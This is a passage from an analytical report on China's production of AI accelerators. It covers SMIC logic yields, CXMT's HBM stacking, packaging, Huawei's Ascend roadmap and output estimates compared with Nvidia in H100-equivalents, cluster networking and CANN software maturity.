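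The formula probably underestimates the yield of large dies. Defects tend to cluster on a few dies, which leaves more of the others free of defects. Accelerators also contain many identical calculating units, usually with some spares, so the maker can switch off a faulty unit and still sell the die.

Some evidence suggests that SMIC's defect density is now lower than in the example. TrendForce relayed a Financial Times report from February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips had doubled in a year to nearly 40%, with a goal of 60%. If that figure refers to dies of 665 mm², it implies about 0.14 defects per cm². At that density, 58% of 400 mm² dies would be good, and a wafer would provide about 82 good dies, compared with 32 of the larger size. Huawei would still gain from smaller dies, but less than in the example. It is unclear what the 40% covers, though, because TSMC made many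 of the 910C's dies.

A national programme needs few wafers. To make a million accelerators a year, each with two 400 mm² dies, a country would need 40,000 wafers a year, or about 3,300 a month, at 50 good dies per wafer. That is 7% of the capacity that Patel and colleagues estimated for SMIC at the end of 2025, or 17% of the lower figure of 20,000 wafers a month. With 665 mm² dies, the country would need almost 12,000 wafers a month. Even a line as small as the one Hua Hong plans could therefore matter a great deal, if it reached the yield in this example and the country could get enough memory.

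A government can tolerate a poor yield more easily than a company can. Phone chips are smaller than accelerator dies and a larger share of them work, so a foundry can earn more from the same wafers by making phone chips. Patel and colleagues say this is why SMIC had allocated only a small share of its capacity to Ascend dies. A state that wants accelerators badly enough can compensate the foundry for the lost earnings or order it to change its priorities.

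### Eight months from wafer to accelerator

Even a finished factory takes months to fill new orders. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan's analysts estimate that SMIC takes about eight months from starting a wafer to finishing a packaged Ascend accelerator, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. Making the wafer takes about six of SMIC's eight months, and packaging and assembly take the other two. TSMC's figure may cover only the wafer, in which case the fair comparison is six months with three.

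Once it is full, a slow line can deliver as many chips a month as a fast one, but it has to hold more unfinished wafers. A factory that starts 10,000 wafers a month has 60,000 in progress if each takes six months, and 30,000 if each takes three. If a machine fault goes unnoticed until engineers test the finished chips, it may affect twice as many wafers on the slower line. The delay also makes planning harder. Wafers that SMIC starts in June won't become accelerators until the following February, so starting more wafers halfway through a year adds nothing to that year's supply.

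Slow production also slows improvements in yield. Engineers who change one step and wait for finished wafers get four rounds of results in two years if each round takes six months, and eight if it takes three. Some defects appear only in finished chips, but engineers can learn about others sooner by inspecting wafers along the way and running short experiments on a few steps at a time, so SMIC probably learns at more than half TSMC's speed.

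### China's own lithography machines

SMIC may not need ASML's newest DUV machines for its best chips. Patel and colleagues say ASML's NXT:1980, which Dutch and American rules still allowed some Chinese factories to buy in 2025, can make 7 nm-class chips. As long as China can import such machines and keep them running, it doesn't need to make its own for N+3.

China has begun to make immersion DUV machines, which Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes as a move towards limited commercial use. The Information, as relayed in bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, expected about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. By comparison, ASML plans to deliver about 130 immersion machines in 2026. Even 20 a year would be less than a quarter of the roughly 90 that China has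 recently imported annually.

The Chinese machines are also slower and less well built than ASML's, and some critical parts still come from Japan. Factories may need many months to qualify the machines. SMIC had been testing one since September 2025. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) points out that China is much stronger in etching and deposition tools. That helps with repeated patterning, which shifts some of the work from lithography to those tools, but every layer still starts with an exposure.

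EUV is much further off. In an EUV machine, a laser hits tiny droplets of tin and turns them into a plasma hot enough to emit EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the system works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten mirrors.

Jacobs, relaying a Reuters investigation in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, writes that a team in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The machine fills almost an entire factory floor. The team included former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, some of them bought at auction. The prototype could generate EUV light but had made no working chips, and James still described it that way in August 2026. The official target for working chips is 2028, although people close to the project consider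 2030 more realistic. One of the main obstacles is the mirrors. ASML gets its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, and the Chinese institute developing a substitute can't yet match their precision.

A separate Chinese effort is also far from high-volume production. At a trade fair in Shanghai, the start-up Langdao Silex presented an EUV light source that it says produces more than 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The company didn't switch it on, so nobody outside has confirmed the figure. It expects to bring the technology to market in another three to five years. ASML's early test machines had sources of about 10 watts in 2007, but that figure was probably measured more strictly, because ASML measures the light after a mirror has collected it and Langdao Silex appears to measure it at the plasma. Later ASML machines had sources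 of 125–150 watts, which still wasn't enough for high-volume production.

TSMC first used EUV in volume in 2019, 12 years after those 10-watt sources. China could be faster, since its engineers know that the technology works and can take old ASML machines apart. But going from a prototype's first working chip to a supply of accelerators requires designing a machine that a factory can run all day, building enough of them, and developing a process around them. In Arizona, TSMC needed about two years from the arrival of the first machines to volume production, even though the machines and process already worked elsewhere. If the Shenzhen prototype makes its first chips in 2030, Chinese factories are unlikely to produce accelerator dies in volume with domestic EUV machines before about 2032, and several years later wouldn't be surprising.

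## Adding memory and packaging

Even a foundry with good yields produces only logic dies, which can't run an AI model until a packaging plant joins them to memory. Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, and SMIC was making more. But Patel and colleagues expected some of the dies to go unused in 2025 because Huawei had too little high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They also note that in trade talks that year, China asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC.

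### How a memory maker builds a stack

HBM doesn't need the newest lithography. Most of the difficulty comes after the factory has printed the memory dies:

1. The factory etches thousands of narrow holes into each wafer of memory dies and fills them with copper. These vertical connections, or through-silicon vias, will carry signals and power between layers.
2. Workers glue the wafer to a stiff carrier and grind it down to about 50 micrometres, roughly the thickness of a hair.
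3. A machine cuts the wafer into dies. Another stacks 8 or 12 of them on a base die, which handles communication with the accelerator, and joins the layers with tiny solder bumps.
4. The maker tests the finished stack.

A stack of HBM3E, the generation CXMT is now trying to make, has 1,024 data connections. Each carries up to 9.6 gigabits a second, for a total of about 1.2 terabytes (TB) a second.

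The maker can test the memory dies first and stack only good ones. But thinning and bonding can damage a good die, and one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer succeeds with probability p, a stack of n layers works with probability pⁿ. For eight layers, that means 92% of stacks work if p is 99%, but only 66% if p is 95%.

CXMT is doing much worse than that. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report from October 2026, puts its HBM3E yield at 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. If all the losses came from stacking eight layers, a 25% yield would mean CXMT adds each layer successfully 84% of the time, compared with 96% at SK hynix. At that rate, CXMT's yield for 12-layer stacks would be about 12%. Some of the losses must come from other steps, so its stacking is probably better than this.

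DonanımHaber's *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı* reports that 25–30% of the eight-layer stacks of CXMT's older HBM3 survive production, but only about 20% pass final approval. It attributes the losses to problems with the vertical connections, layer alignment and bonding. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the Reuters range.

### Finding the binding constraint

A planner can estimate how many accelerators a country could finish with one formula:

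accelerators = packaging yield × the smallest of
- good logic dies ÷ logic dies per accelerator
- good memory stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator
- packages that the packaging lines can start

Patel and colleagues estimate that China stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign memory before the US controls took effect. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the controls' announcement and the compliance deadline. An Ascend 910C with 128 gigabytes (GB) of memory needs eight stacks of 16 GB each.

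13 million ÷ 8 ≈ 1.6 million packages

1.6 million × 80% packaging yield ≈ 1.3 million accelerators

Each 910C also needs two logic dies, so the 2.9 million dies from TSMC would fill 1.45 million packages, or about 1.16 million finished accelerators. With those dies alone, Huawei would have run out of logic dies slightly before memory. With SMIC's dies added, memory became the limit, and more logic dies would not have produced more accelerators.

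Epoch AI uses the same method to estimate how much of the stockpile was left at the start of 2026. It assumes Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million. By then Huawei had made about 300,000 of the older 910B, with four stacks each, and 610,000 of the 910C. Making these chips used up 7.6 million stacks, including packaging losses. The remaining 2.8 million were enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI raises the figure to 430,000 to allow for memory smuggled in 2025, but calls this addition speculative.

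Huawei can't use most of the leftover stacks in its newest accelerator, the Ascend 950DT, because they are HBM2E, an older generation, and the 950DT needs larger and faster stacks. Stockpiled memory therefore loses value when accelerator designs change, even if it still works.

### CXMT's expansion

Once the stockpile is gone, China's output depends mainly on CXMT and on whatever foreign memory still gets in. SemiAnalysis, the firm Patel and colleagues work for, forecasts how many wafers a month CXMT will devote to HBM, in figures that Epoch AI cites:

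| Year | Wafers a month for HBM |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 30,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 |

Epoch AI treats these as year-end rates and allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing an accelerator. With these assumptions, its median estimate is that CXMT and the smaller XMC could supply enough HBM for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026.

Yield matters about as much as the number of wafers. If each wafer holds 500 memory dies (an assumed round number), 30,000 wafers a month could make at most 1.9 million eight-layer stacks. At a 25% yield, about 470,000 of those stacks would work. Each 950DT accelerator uses four, so with an 80% packaging yield, that would be enough for about 94,000 accelerators a month. At SK hynix's stack yield of 70%, it would be enough for about 260,000. CXMT could get the same increase by nearly tripling its wafer production, but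 that would cost far more.

In the same example, memory takes many more wafers than logic. SMIC would need to start only about 4,700 logic wafers a month to supply 94,000 accelerators, assuming 50 good 400 mm² dies per wafer as in the earlier yield example.

By late 2026 there was little public sign of CXMT's forecast growth. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, published in November, reported that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT's HBM3E was in "risk production", an early run before the process is fully qualified, and CXMT expected limited production by the end of the year. In testing, the chip performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3. XMC has been building a line for 3,000 wafers a month since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed any output. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 accelerators for 2026 therefore looks optimistic, unless CXMT has quietly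 supplied Huawei with a lot of older HBM.

CXMT has had a false start before. In August 2024, *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* (Tom's Hardware) relayed a report that CXMT was mass-producing HBM2 two years early. A planner should ask how many stacks have passed a customer's tests, because "mass production" can mean very few usable stacks.

CXMT has the money to expand. It made a profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026. A plant in Shanghai for stacking and packaging HBM was due by the end of the year, and Tom's Hardware gives its capacity as about 30,000 "units" a month. A unit is more likely to be a wafer than a single stack. That would match SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026, whereas 30,000 stacks a month would be enough for only 6,000 950DTs.

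The memory shortage has raised prices. Huawei raised the indicated price of a 950DT card by 20–50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. Huawei has also moved the release of its successor, the 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027, Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, published in the state-owned Global Times. But Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relays an unverified report that Huawei has told some customers the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK hynix memory.

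Huawei is also designing its own memory. In February 2027, it plans to present an HBM design with twice the data connection density of current Samsung and SK hynix products, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). It isn't clear how close the design is to production, and someone would still have to manufacture it.

### Two versions of the Ascend 950

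Huawei partly got around the shortage by selling the same logic dies with two kinds of memory. The 950PR has 128 GB of memory that can deliver 1.6 TB a second, while the 950DT has up to 144 GB and delivers 4 TB a second.

The split works because a chatbot answers in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. The accelerator can use each number it fetches from memory in many calculations, so it spends most of its time calculating. In the second, called decode, the chatbot writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the accelerator has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token.

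If a model takes up 100 GB and the accelerator has to read all of it from memory for every token, the 950PR could generate at most 16 tokens per second for one user and the 950DT at most 40. Serving many users with each read raises the total, but the 950DT keeps its advantage.

Huawei gives this as its reason for the 950PR, and adds that recommendation systems also depend more on computation than on memory bandwidth. Epoch AI thinks the main reason was a shortage of HBM. When the 950PR went into mass production in early 2026, CXMT was making very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory that phones use.

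Huawei calls the Ascend 950PR's memory "low-cost HBM", but doesn't say who makes it. A purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies for normal HBM, so Epoch AI suspects it is something closer to LPDDR. Epoch AI expects half of Huawei's accelerators in 2026 to be 950PRs, so a production estimate that assumes every Ascend needs HBM would be far too low.

Huawei's next generation has the same split. DonanımHaber's *Huawei’nin hedefinde Nvidia’nın çip imparatorluğu var* lists memory bandwidth of 9.6 TB/s for the 960DT and only 2.4 TB/s for the 960PR, which is due in the third quarter of 2027.

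### Packaging and its tools

In the packaging plant, machines place the logic dies and memory stacks on the interposer and solder thousands of tiny connections. The assembly then goes onto a larger base that connects it to the circuit board. The materials expand by different amounts when they heat up, so a large package can warp and break some of its joints.

Each component added to a package is another chance for assembly to fail. A 910C has two logic dies and eight memory stacks. If each has a 98% chance of surviving assembly, about 82% of packages work, close to the 80% in the stockpile calculation. A 950DT has six components, so about 89% of its packages would work at the same success rate.

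Packaging is one of China's stronger areas. Companies such as JCET and Tongfu have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and both are building capacity to stack CXMT's memory dies. Huawei will also need them to package its accelerators, whose performance it plans to quadruple between the 950 and the 970, which is due in late 2028. Epoch AI thinks most of that improvement would have to come from larger dies or more dies per package, because SMIC's N+4 process is only a little denser than N+3.

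A newer method, hybrid bonding, joins two pieces of silicon without solder. A machine polishes both surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat and presses them together so that their copper pads fuse. The pads can be much smaller than solder bumps, so many more connections fit in the same area. But a speck of dust between the surfaces can leave a gap and break many connections. YMTC, a Chinese maker of storage chips, already uses the method in its products.

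Epoch AI lists the tools for stacking and hybrid bonding, and most of them are outside the export controls:

| Step | Main toolmakers | Export-controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching holes for vertical connections | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's tools only |
| Filling the holes with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning wafers | Disco, Accretech | Limited restrictions |
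| Cutting wafers into dies | Disco, Panasonic | No |
| Gluing wafers to carriers and aligning them | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No |
| Bonding two whole wafers | EV Group | No |
| Bonding tested dies to a wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and finding defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

China can therefore buy most of what it needs to bond two layers. Stacks of three or more depend more on the controlled tools, because signals have to pass through the middle layers. Chinese demand seems to be growing, since China's share of sales at the Dutch toolmaker Besi rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. This is only weak evidence about hybrid bonding, because Besi also sells tools for other kinds of packaging.

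### LogicFolding

Huawei wants to use hybrid bonding to stack logic dies, an approach it calls LogicFolding. Two layers could fit up to twice as many transistors in the same area as one, without EUV. Some signals would also travel shorter distances, because they could go straight up to the next layer instead of across a wide die.

Huawei started with a phone chip in 2026, folding only its most critical parts. It reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint, 41% lower power use and a 13% higher peak speed. The power and speed figures come from different settings, so a user can't have both gains at once. The higher density doesn't let SMIC make more transistors from the same number of wafers, because each layer uses its own piece of a wafer.

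An accelerator is much harder to fold than a phone chip, partly because of yield. If a factory bonds untested pairs of the phone dies in Epoch AI's yield example, both dies will be good in about half of the pairs. At the same defect density, that share falls to about 12% for 400 mm² dies, the size in the Ascend 950, and to 1–2% for 800 mm² dies. These figures exclude failures in the bonding itself.

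Testing the dies first and bonding only good ones would avoid most of this loss. But according to Epoch AI, LogicFolding depends most on machines that bond two whole wafers at once. These machines can easily bond a good die to a bad one.

Heat is the other problem. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend draws hundreds. If an Ascend drew 500 watts (an assumed figure) across 800 mm² of logic, it would produce more than eight times as much heat per square centimetre as the phone chip. In a stack, heat from the layer farther from the cooler also has to pass through the other layer, which produces heat of its own. YMTC's experience helps less here, because storage chips run fairly cool and can tolerate some defects.

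Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in several more generations of phone chips before using it in an accelerator. Those phones sell in the tens of millions, which should give engineers many chances to find problems. The first accelerator on its roadmap to use LogicFolding is the Ascend 990, due in 2030.

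## Measuring a programme by usable computing power

A planner can't learn much from a count of finished accelerators, because accelerators differ so much in speed. In FP4, a fast but imprecise number format, Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 thousand trillion calculations a second (13.5 PFLOPS), while Huawei's Ascend 950 can do 2 PFLOPS. A million Ascend 950s therefore have about the same total rated speed as 150,000 B300s.

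Programs also never use all of an accelerator's rated speed, since it spends part of its time waiting for data. A better measure of what a programme delivers is

usable computing power = units × rated speed per unit × utilisation

where utilisation is the share of the rated speed that real programs achieve.

### The H100-equivalent

The usual unit for the first two factors is the H100-equivalent, named after a GPU that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI takes an accelerator's speed in FP8, a more precise format than FP4, and divides it by the H100's 1.979 PFLOPS. The Ascend 950 is rated at 1 PFLOPS in FP8, so it counts as about half an H100. The older 910C can't calculate in FP8, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 in FP16, which is more precise still.

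The number of H100s a chip counts as depends on the number format. Huawei's planned 960PR is twice as fast as its planned 960DT in FP4, but the two have the same FP8 speed and so count as the same number of H100s. The unit also leaves out memory, software and the links between accelerators, all of which affect utilisation. In a test that Epoch AI cites, each GPU in an Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens a second with one program for serving AI models and 9,228 with another, on identical hardware and at the same speed for each user.

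### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026. Epoch AI reached this estimate by adding up the memory that Huawei can get from each source. The table's last column is calculated from the ratings above and Epoch AI's total.

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
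| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Nvidia's 5.9 million accelerators come to 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei therefore makes about a quarter as many units but less than 4% as much computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, that figure rises only to 6%.

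Lower utilisation on Huawei's hardware would widen the gap. If programs used 40% of the rated speed of Nvidia's hardware and 30% of Huawei's (both invented figures), Huawei's share of usable computing power would fall to just under 3%.

The third of Huawei's units that depend on foreign HBM provide 43% of its H100-equivalents. Some of the 910Cs also contain logic dies from TSMC. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's. Most of that would come from the 950PR, whose memory supplier is unclear. Accelerators with Chinese HBM provide only about 0.5% as much computing power as Nvidia's output, and even these probably contain dies that SMIC printed on imported machines.

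Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produces 80% of the computing power that Chinese companies produce, which implies a national total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

### Ranking by memory bandwidth

Huawei's accelerators compare better with Nvidia's on memory bandwidth than on rated speed. Memory bandwidth is how fast an accelerator can read its memory, and it often limits how fast a chatbot can write its answers. The 950DT has about a seventh of the B300's FP4 speed but half its memory bandwidth, at 4 terabytes (TB) a second compared with 8. Counting only accelerators with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output has 1.4% as much total memory bandwidth as Nvidia's. That is nearly three times the equivalent figure for rated speed.

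Epoch AI also suggests that the two companies may be tied on bandwidth per dollar, if a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000. The 950DT's indicated price has since risen to more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. At that price, the chip provides about half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300. But a Chinese company can't legally buy a B300 for $40,000, so it may still find the 950DT good value.

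A planner should choose the measure that fits the work. Rated speed matters more for training a model and for reading long prompts, and bandwidth matters more for writing answers. A programme that reports only one may have chosen the one that looks better.

### Competing production estimates

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues published forecasts that look much higher or much lower than Epoch AI's, depending on how much memory Huawei can get. With enough memory, they thought, Huawei could use the available logic dies to make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, equivalent to about 4 million H100s, or 17% of Nvidia's output. With only Chinese HBM, they expected it to make 250,000–300,000 910Cs.

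The higher figure depends heavily on yield. Five million 910Cs need 10 million logic dies of about 665 mm². At 32 good dies per wafer, the better yield in the earlier examples, SMIC would need to process about 26,000 wafers a month. At 14 good dies, it would need to process about 60,000, which is all the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC in 2026.

The lower figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM. Patel and colleagues also said that Huawei couldn't make even a million accelerators in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because of the 950PR, which uses slower memory instead of HBM. Patel and colleagues had mentioned slower memory as an option but thought it unsuitable for leading language models and for serving AI models on a large scale.

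Little later production data exists to settle the question. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units in 2026, but that is also a forecast. The figure for the 950PR comes from a reported shipping plan. In September 2026, Huawei acknowledged that it couldn't make enough accelerators to meet Chinese demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*.

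The estimate for Chinese HBM may be too high because CXMT has started slowly, and Tom's Hardware notes that Huawei doesn't say who makes the HBM it designs. If Huawei got no Chinese HBM at all in 2026, Epoch AI's estimate would fall to 1.26 million units and 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei also shipped only half the planned 950PRs, that figure would fall to about 2.5%. The estimate of "under 4%" is therefore fairly safe, but the number of units is much less certain.

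### Projections to 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM. Nvidia would make nearly 100 million, so Huawei's share would be about 1%. Measured by memory bandwidth, it would be 3.2%.

These figures use the previous section's forecasts of CXMT's HBM production. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as Chinese rivals such as Cambricon and Alibaba buy more. It assumes that XMC, a smaller producer, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei, and that Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in each of the next two years. It also assumes that logic dies and packaging never run short. A shortage of either would make Huawei's output lower than estimated.

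Timing matters a lot in the early years. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for accelerators with Chinese HBM is a quarter of what it would otherwise be, after allowing for CXMT's gradual expansion during the year and the five months from wafer to accelerator. Multiplying a factory's year-end monthly capacity by 12 will therefore usually overstate its output for a year in which it expands quickly.

The reason for the gap with Nvidia also changes. Epoch AI breaks it into two parts:

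| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | Almost 200 times | About 100 times |

By 2028, more memory would help Huawei less, because each gigabyte would go into a much slower accelerator than Nvidia's. In an implausible scenario described by Epoch AI, Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese makers, at a cost of more than $40 billion, and still makes only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

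The 2028 estimates are uncertain partly because Nvidia hasn't settled the design of its next flagship, Rubin Ultra. Epoch AI thinks the chip could be anywhere from as fast as Rubin to twice as fast. But even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much computing power as Huawei would with Chinese HBM.

For 2030, Epoch AI offers only a rough calculation. It assumes that Chinese factories will process 2 million memory-chip wafers a month by the end of the year and use 30% of them for HBM, about 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Some analysts expect only 1.4 million memory-chip wafers a month. Under Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions, Huawei would make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12–18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. Nvidia will presumably make more in 2030, so Huawei's output would be a smaller percentage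 of Nvidia's that year.

### Huawei's accelerated roadmap

Huawei updated its plans in September 2026, after Epoch AI made these estimates. It brought the Ascend 960DT forward and published specifications for accelerators up to 2029. In the table, Huawei's figures come from Tom's Hardware and Nvidia's from *Huawei становится китайской Nvidia* (2026).

| Accelerator | Due | FP8 speed (PFLOPS) | H100-equivalents | FP4 speed (PFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
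|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 1.0 | 4 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 1.0 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 14 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 28 | 38.4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 17.5 | 8.8 | 35 | 22 |

The new schedule weakens one of Epoch AI's conclusions. It expected the gap in FP4 speed per accelerator to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, the ratio of Rubin's speed to the Ascend 950's. If the 960DT arrives on time, the gap will be about 9 times. Huawei would still be years behind, since even the Ascend 980, due in 2029, has less than half of Rubin's FP8 speed. The 980 would have more memory bandwidth than Rubin, but by then Nvidia will probably be selling Rubin's successor.

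A faster accelerator doesn't increase Huawei's total output if memory is the bottleneck. The 960DT has 288 gigabytes (GB) of memory, as much as three of the 96 GB 950DTs in Epoch AI's model. Together, those three would have 50% more FP8 speed and 25% more bandwidth than one 960DT. With the 960DT, engineers would have to link fewer accelerators together, but it needs faster memory, which is harder for Chinese companies to make.

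The update's effect on the 2030 estimate is also mixed. Epoch AI had assumed that the 980 would reach 16 PFLOPS in FP4, and Huawei now plans 28. But if Epoch AI assumed that FP8 would be half as fast as FP4, as on the Ascend 950, it expected 8 PFLOPS in FP8, slightly more than the 7.2 Huawei plans. Huawei calls the 980's figures preliminary, and the launch dates aren't evidence of how many accelerators it can make.

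### Linking thousands of weaker accelerators

Huawei compensates for its slower accelerators mainly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while an Nvidia NVL72 rack links 72 GPUs. The Huawei system's theoretical speed is about 300 H100-equivalents, compared with about 160 for an NVL72 with B200 GPUs, so Huawei uses more than five times as many accelerators to get less than twice the speed.

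The connections between chips matter as much as the total speed. Inside the Nvidia rack, all 72 GPUs can each send 900 gigabytes a second to the others at the same time, but the rate drops to about 100 for traffic leaving the rack. Each accelerator in Huawei's CloudMatrix can send 400 gigabytes a second to any of the other 383. Nvidia's system is therefore better for work that fits on 72 GPUs, while Huawei's may be better for work that needs a few hundred accelerators to exchange data constantly.

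Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can link up to 8,192 accelerators, but not all at full speed. The network has three levels:

1. Each rack has 64 accelerators.
2. Sixteen racks form a pod of 1,024.
3. Another layer of switches connects eight pods.

Neighbouring accelerators have the fastest connections. Data sent to a distant accelerator has to pass through shared parts of the network, which can become congested. Huawei advertises 2 TB/s per accelerator, which Epoch AI takes to mean 1 TB/s in each direction. That is how fast an accelerator can send data into the network. The data may arrive more slowly, and Huawei hasn't published the figures that would show by how much.

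If a training step takes 8 seconds of calculation and 2 seconds of waiting for data, utilisation is at most 80%. A cluster of slower accelerators with the same total speed might also calculate for 8 seconds but wait another 8 for data, in which case its utilisation is at most 50%. Adding accelerators shortens the calculation but can lengthen the wait.

Some models, such as mixture-of-experts models, suit the SuperPoD better than others. A mixture-of-experts model consists of many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Engineers can spread the experts over many accelerators so that each accelerator has less to store and calculate. The accelerators then exchange a huge number of very small messages, so the bandwidth of each link matters less, although the software still has to keep most of the traffic local.

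There is little evidence yet from real SuperPoDs. Huawei says they are in large-scale commercial use, but Tom's Hardware reports that the one Huawei showed publicly in July 2026 had 1,024 accelerators. That is the size of a single pod, so the system probably didn't test the top layer of switches. Huawei (2026) also announced that customers are getting a cluster of 256,000 accelerators, made up of many SuperPoDs. Completing it in 2026 would use about a sixth of the year's estimated production.

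Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods* reported that in 2025 Huawei planned an Atlas 960 system with up to 15,488 accelerators, but the Atlas 960E it presented a year later has 4,096. The 960E has the same total FP8 speed as a full Atlas 950 SuperPoD, but Huawei claims that it trains a very large model up to 2.3 times as fast, DonanımHaber reports. If Huawei compared full-size systems using FP8, the Atlas 950 used at most 43% of its rated speed, because the 960E can't have used more than 100%.

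### CANN, CUDA and training on Ascend

Much of Nvidia's advantage in utilisation comes from software. The largest AI companies push Nvidia's GPUs to their limits and find the slow parts of CUDA, which Nvidia then fixes. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, has had fewer demanding users. Epoch AI thinks CANN could improve in the same way, because Chinese AI companies are short of computing power and have a strong reason to make Ascends work well.

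Huawei has also made its hardware easier to program. Older Ascends applied one instruction to a long row of numbers, which is efficient but awkward for programmers. The 950 can also run many small threads that follow their own paths through a program, as Nvidia's GPUs do. This should make it easier to adapt software written for CUDA. According to Huawei's *Ascend* (2025), the company also set up a technical steering committee for CANN in 2025 as part of a move to open-source development. Outside developers can now fix many parts of CANN themselves.

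DeepSeek's failed attempt to train its R2 model on Ascends is the best-known evidence against CANN. But it happened before September 2025, so it can't have involved the 950, which went into production in 2026. *Huawei становится китайской Nvidia*, a report from December 2026, states that DeepSeek has made its models run much faster on the 950DT but still relies on Nvidia to train its large ones.

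Serving a model is easier than training one because a company can divide its users among many small groups of accelerators. If one group fails, the others keep working. Training a large model requires tens of thousands of accelerators to work in step for weeks, so one slow link or software fault can hold up all of them.

Claims that a model "runs on Chinese chips" often refer to serving the model rather than training it. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, presents a model from the Chinese company Zhipu as an example of training on domestic chips. According to Zhipu, the model, GLM-5.3-Flash, ran entirely on 100,000 Chinese chips and processed 62 trillion tokens. But this was in a trial before its release, so the chips were probably serving a finished model. The trial was still large, since all AI services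 in China processed about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026.

Chen also reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers supported SenseTime's SenseNova Loop-9B on the day of its release. Judging by its name, the model has 9 billion parameters. In an interview published by Huawei (2026), the company's chip scientist Liao Heng said he expects China's leading AI companies to train models with 10–40 trillion parameters in the next two years, over a thousand times as many. Huawei expects numerous Chinese developers to start training on the 950DT in 2027. If one of them trains a leading model from start to finish on Ascends and publishes how long it took, that would be much better evidence about CANN.

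### A large share of the home market

Chinese chips have most of the Chinese market. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reports these forecasts from TrendForce:

| Share of China's AI server market | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip suppliers | 46% | 56% |
| Chips designed by Chinese internet companies | 20% | 23% |
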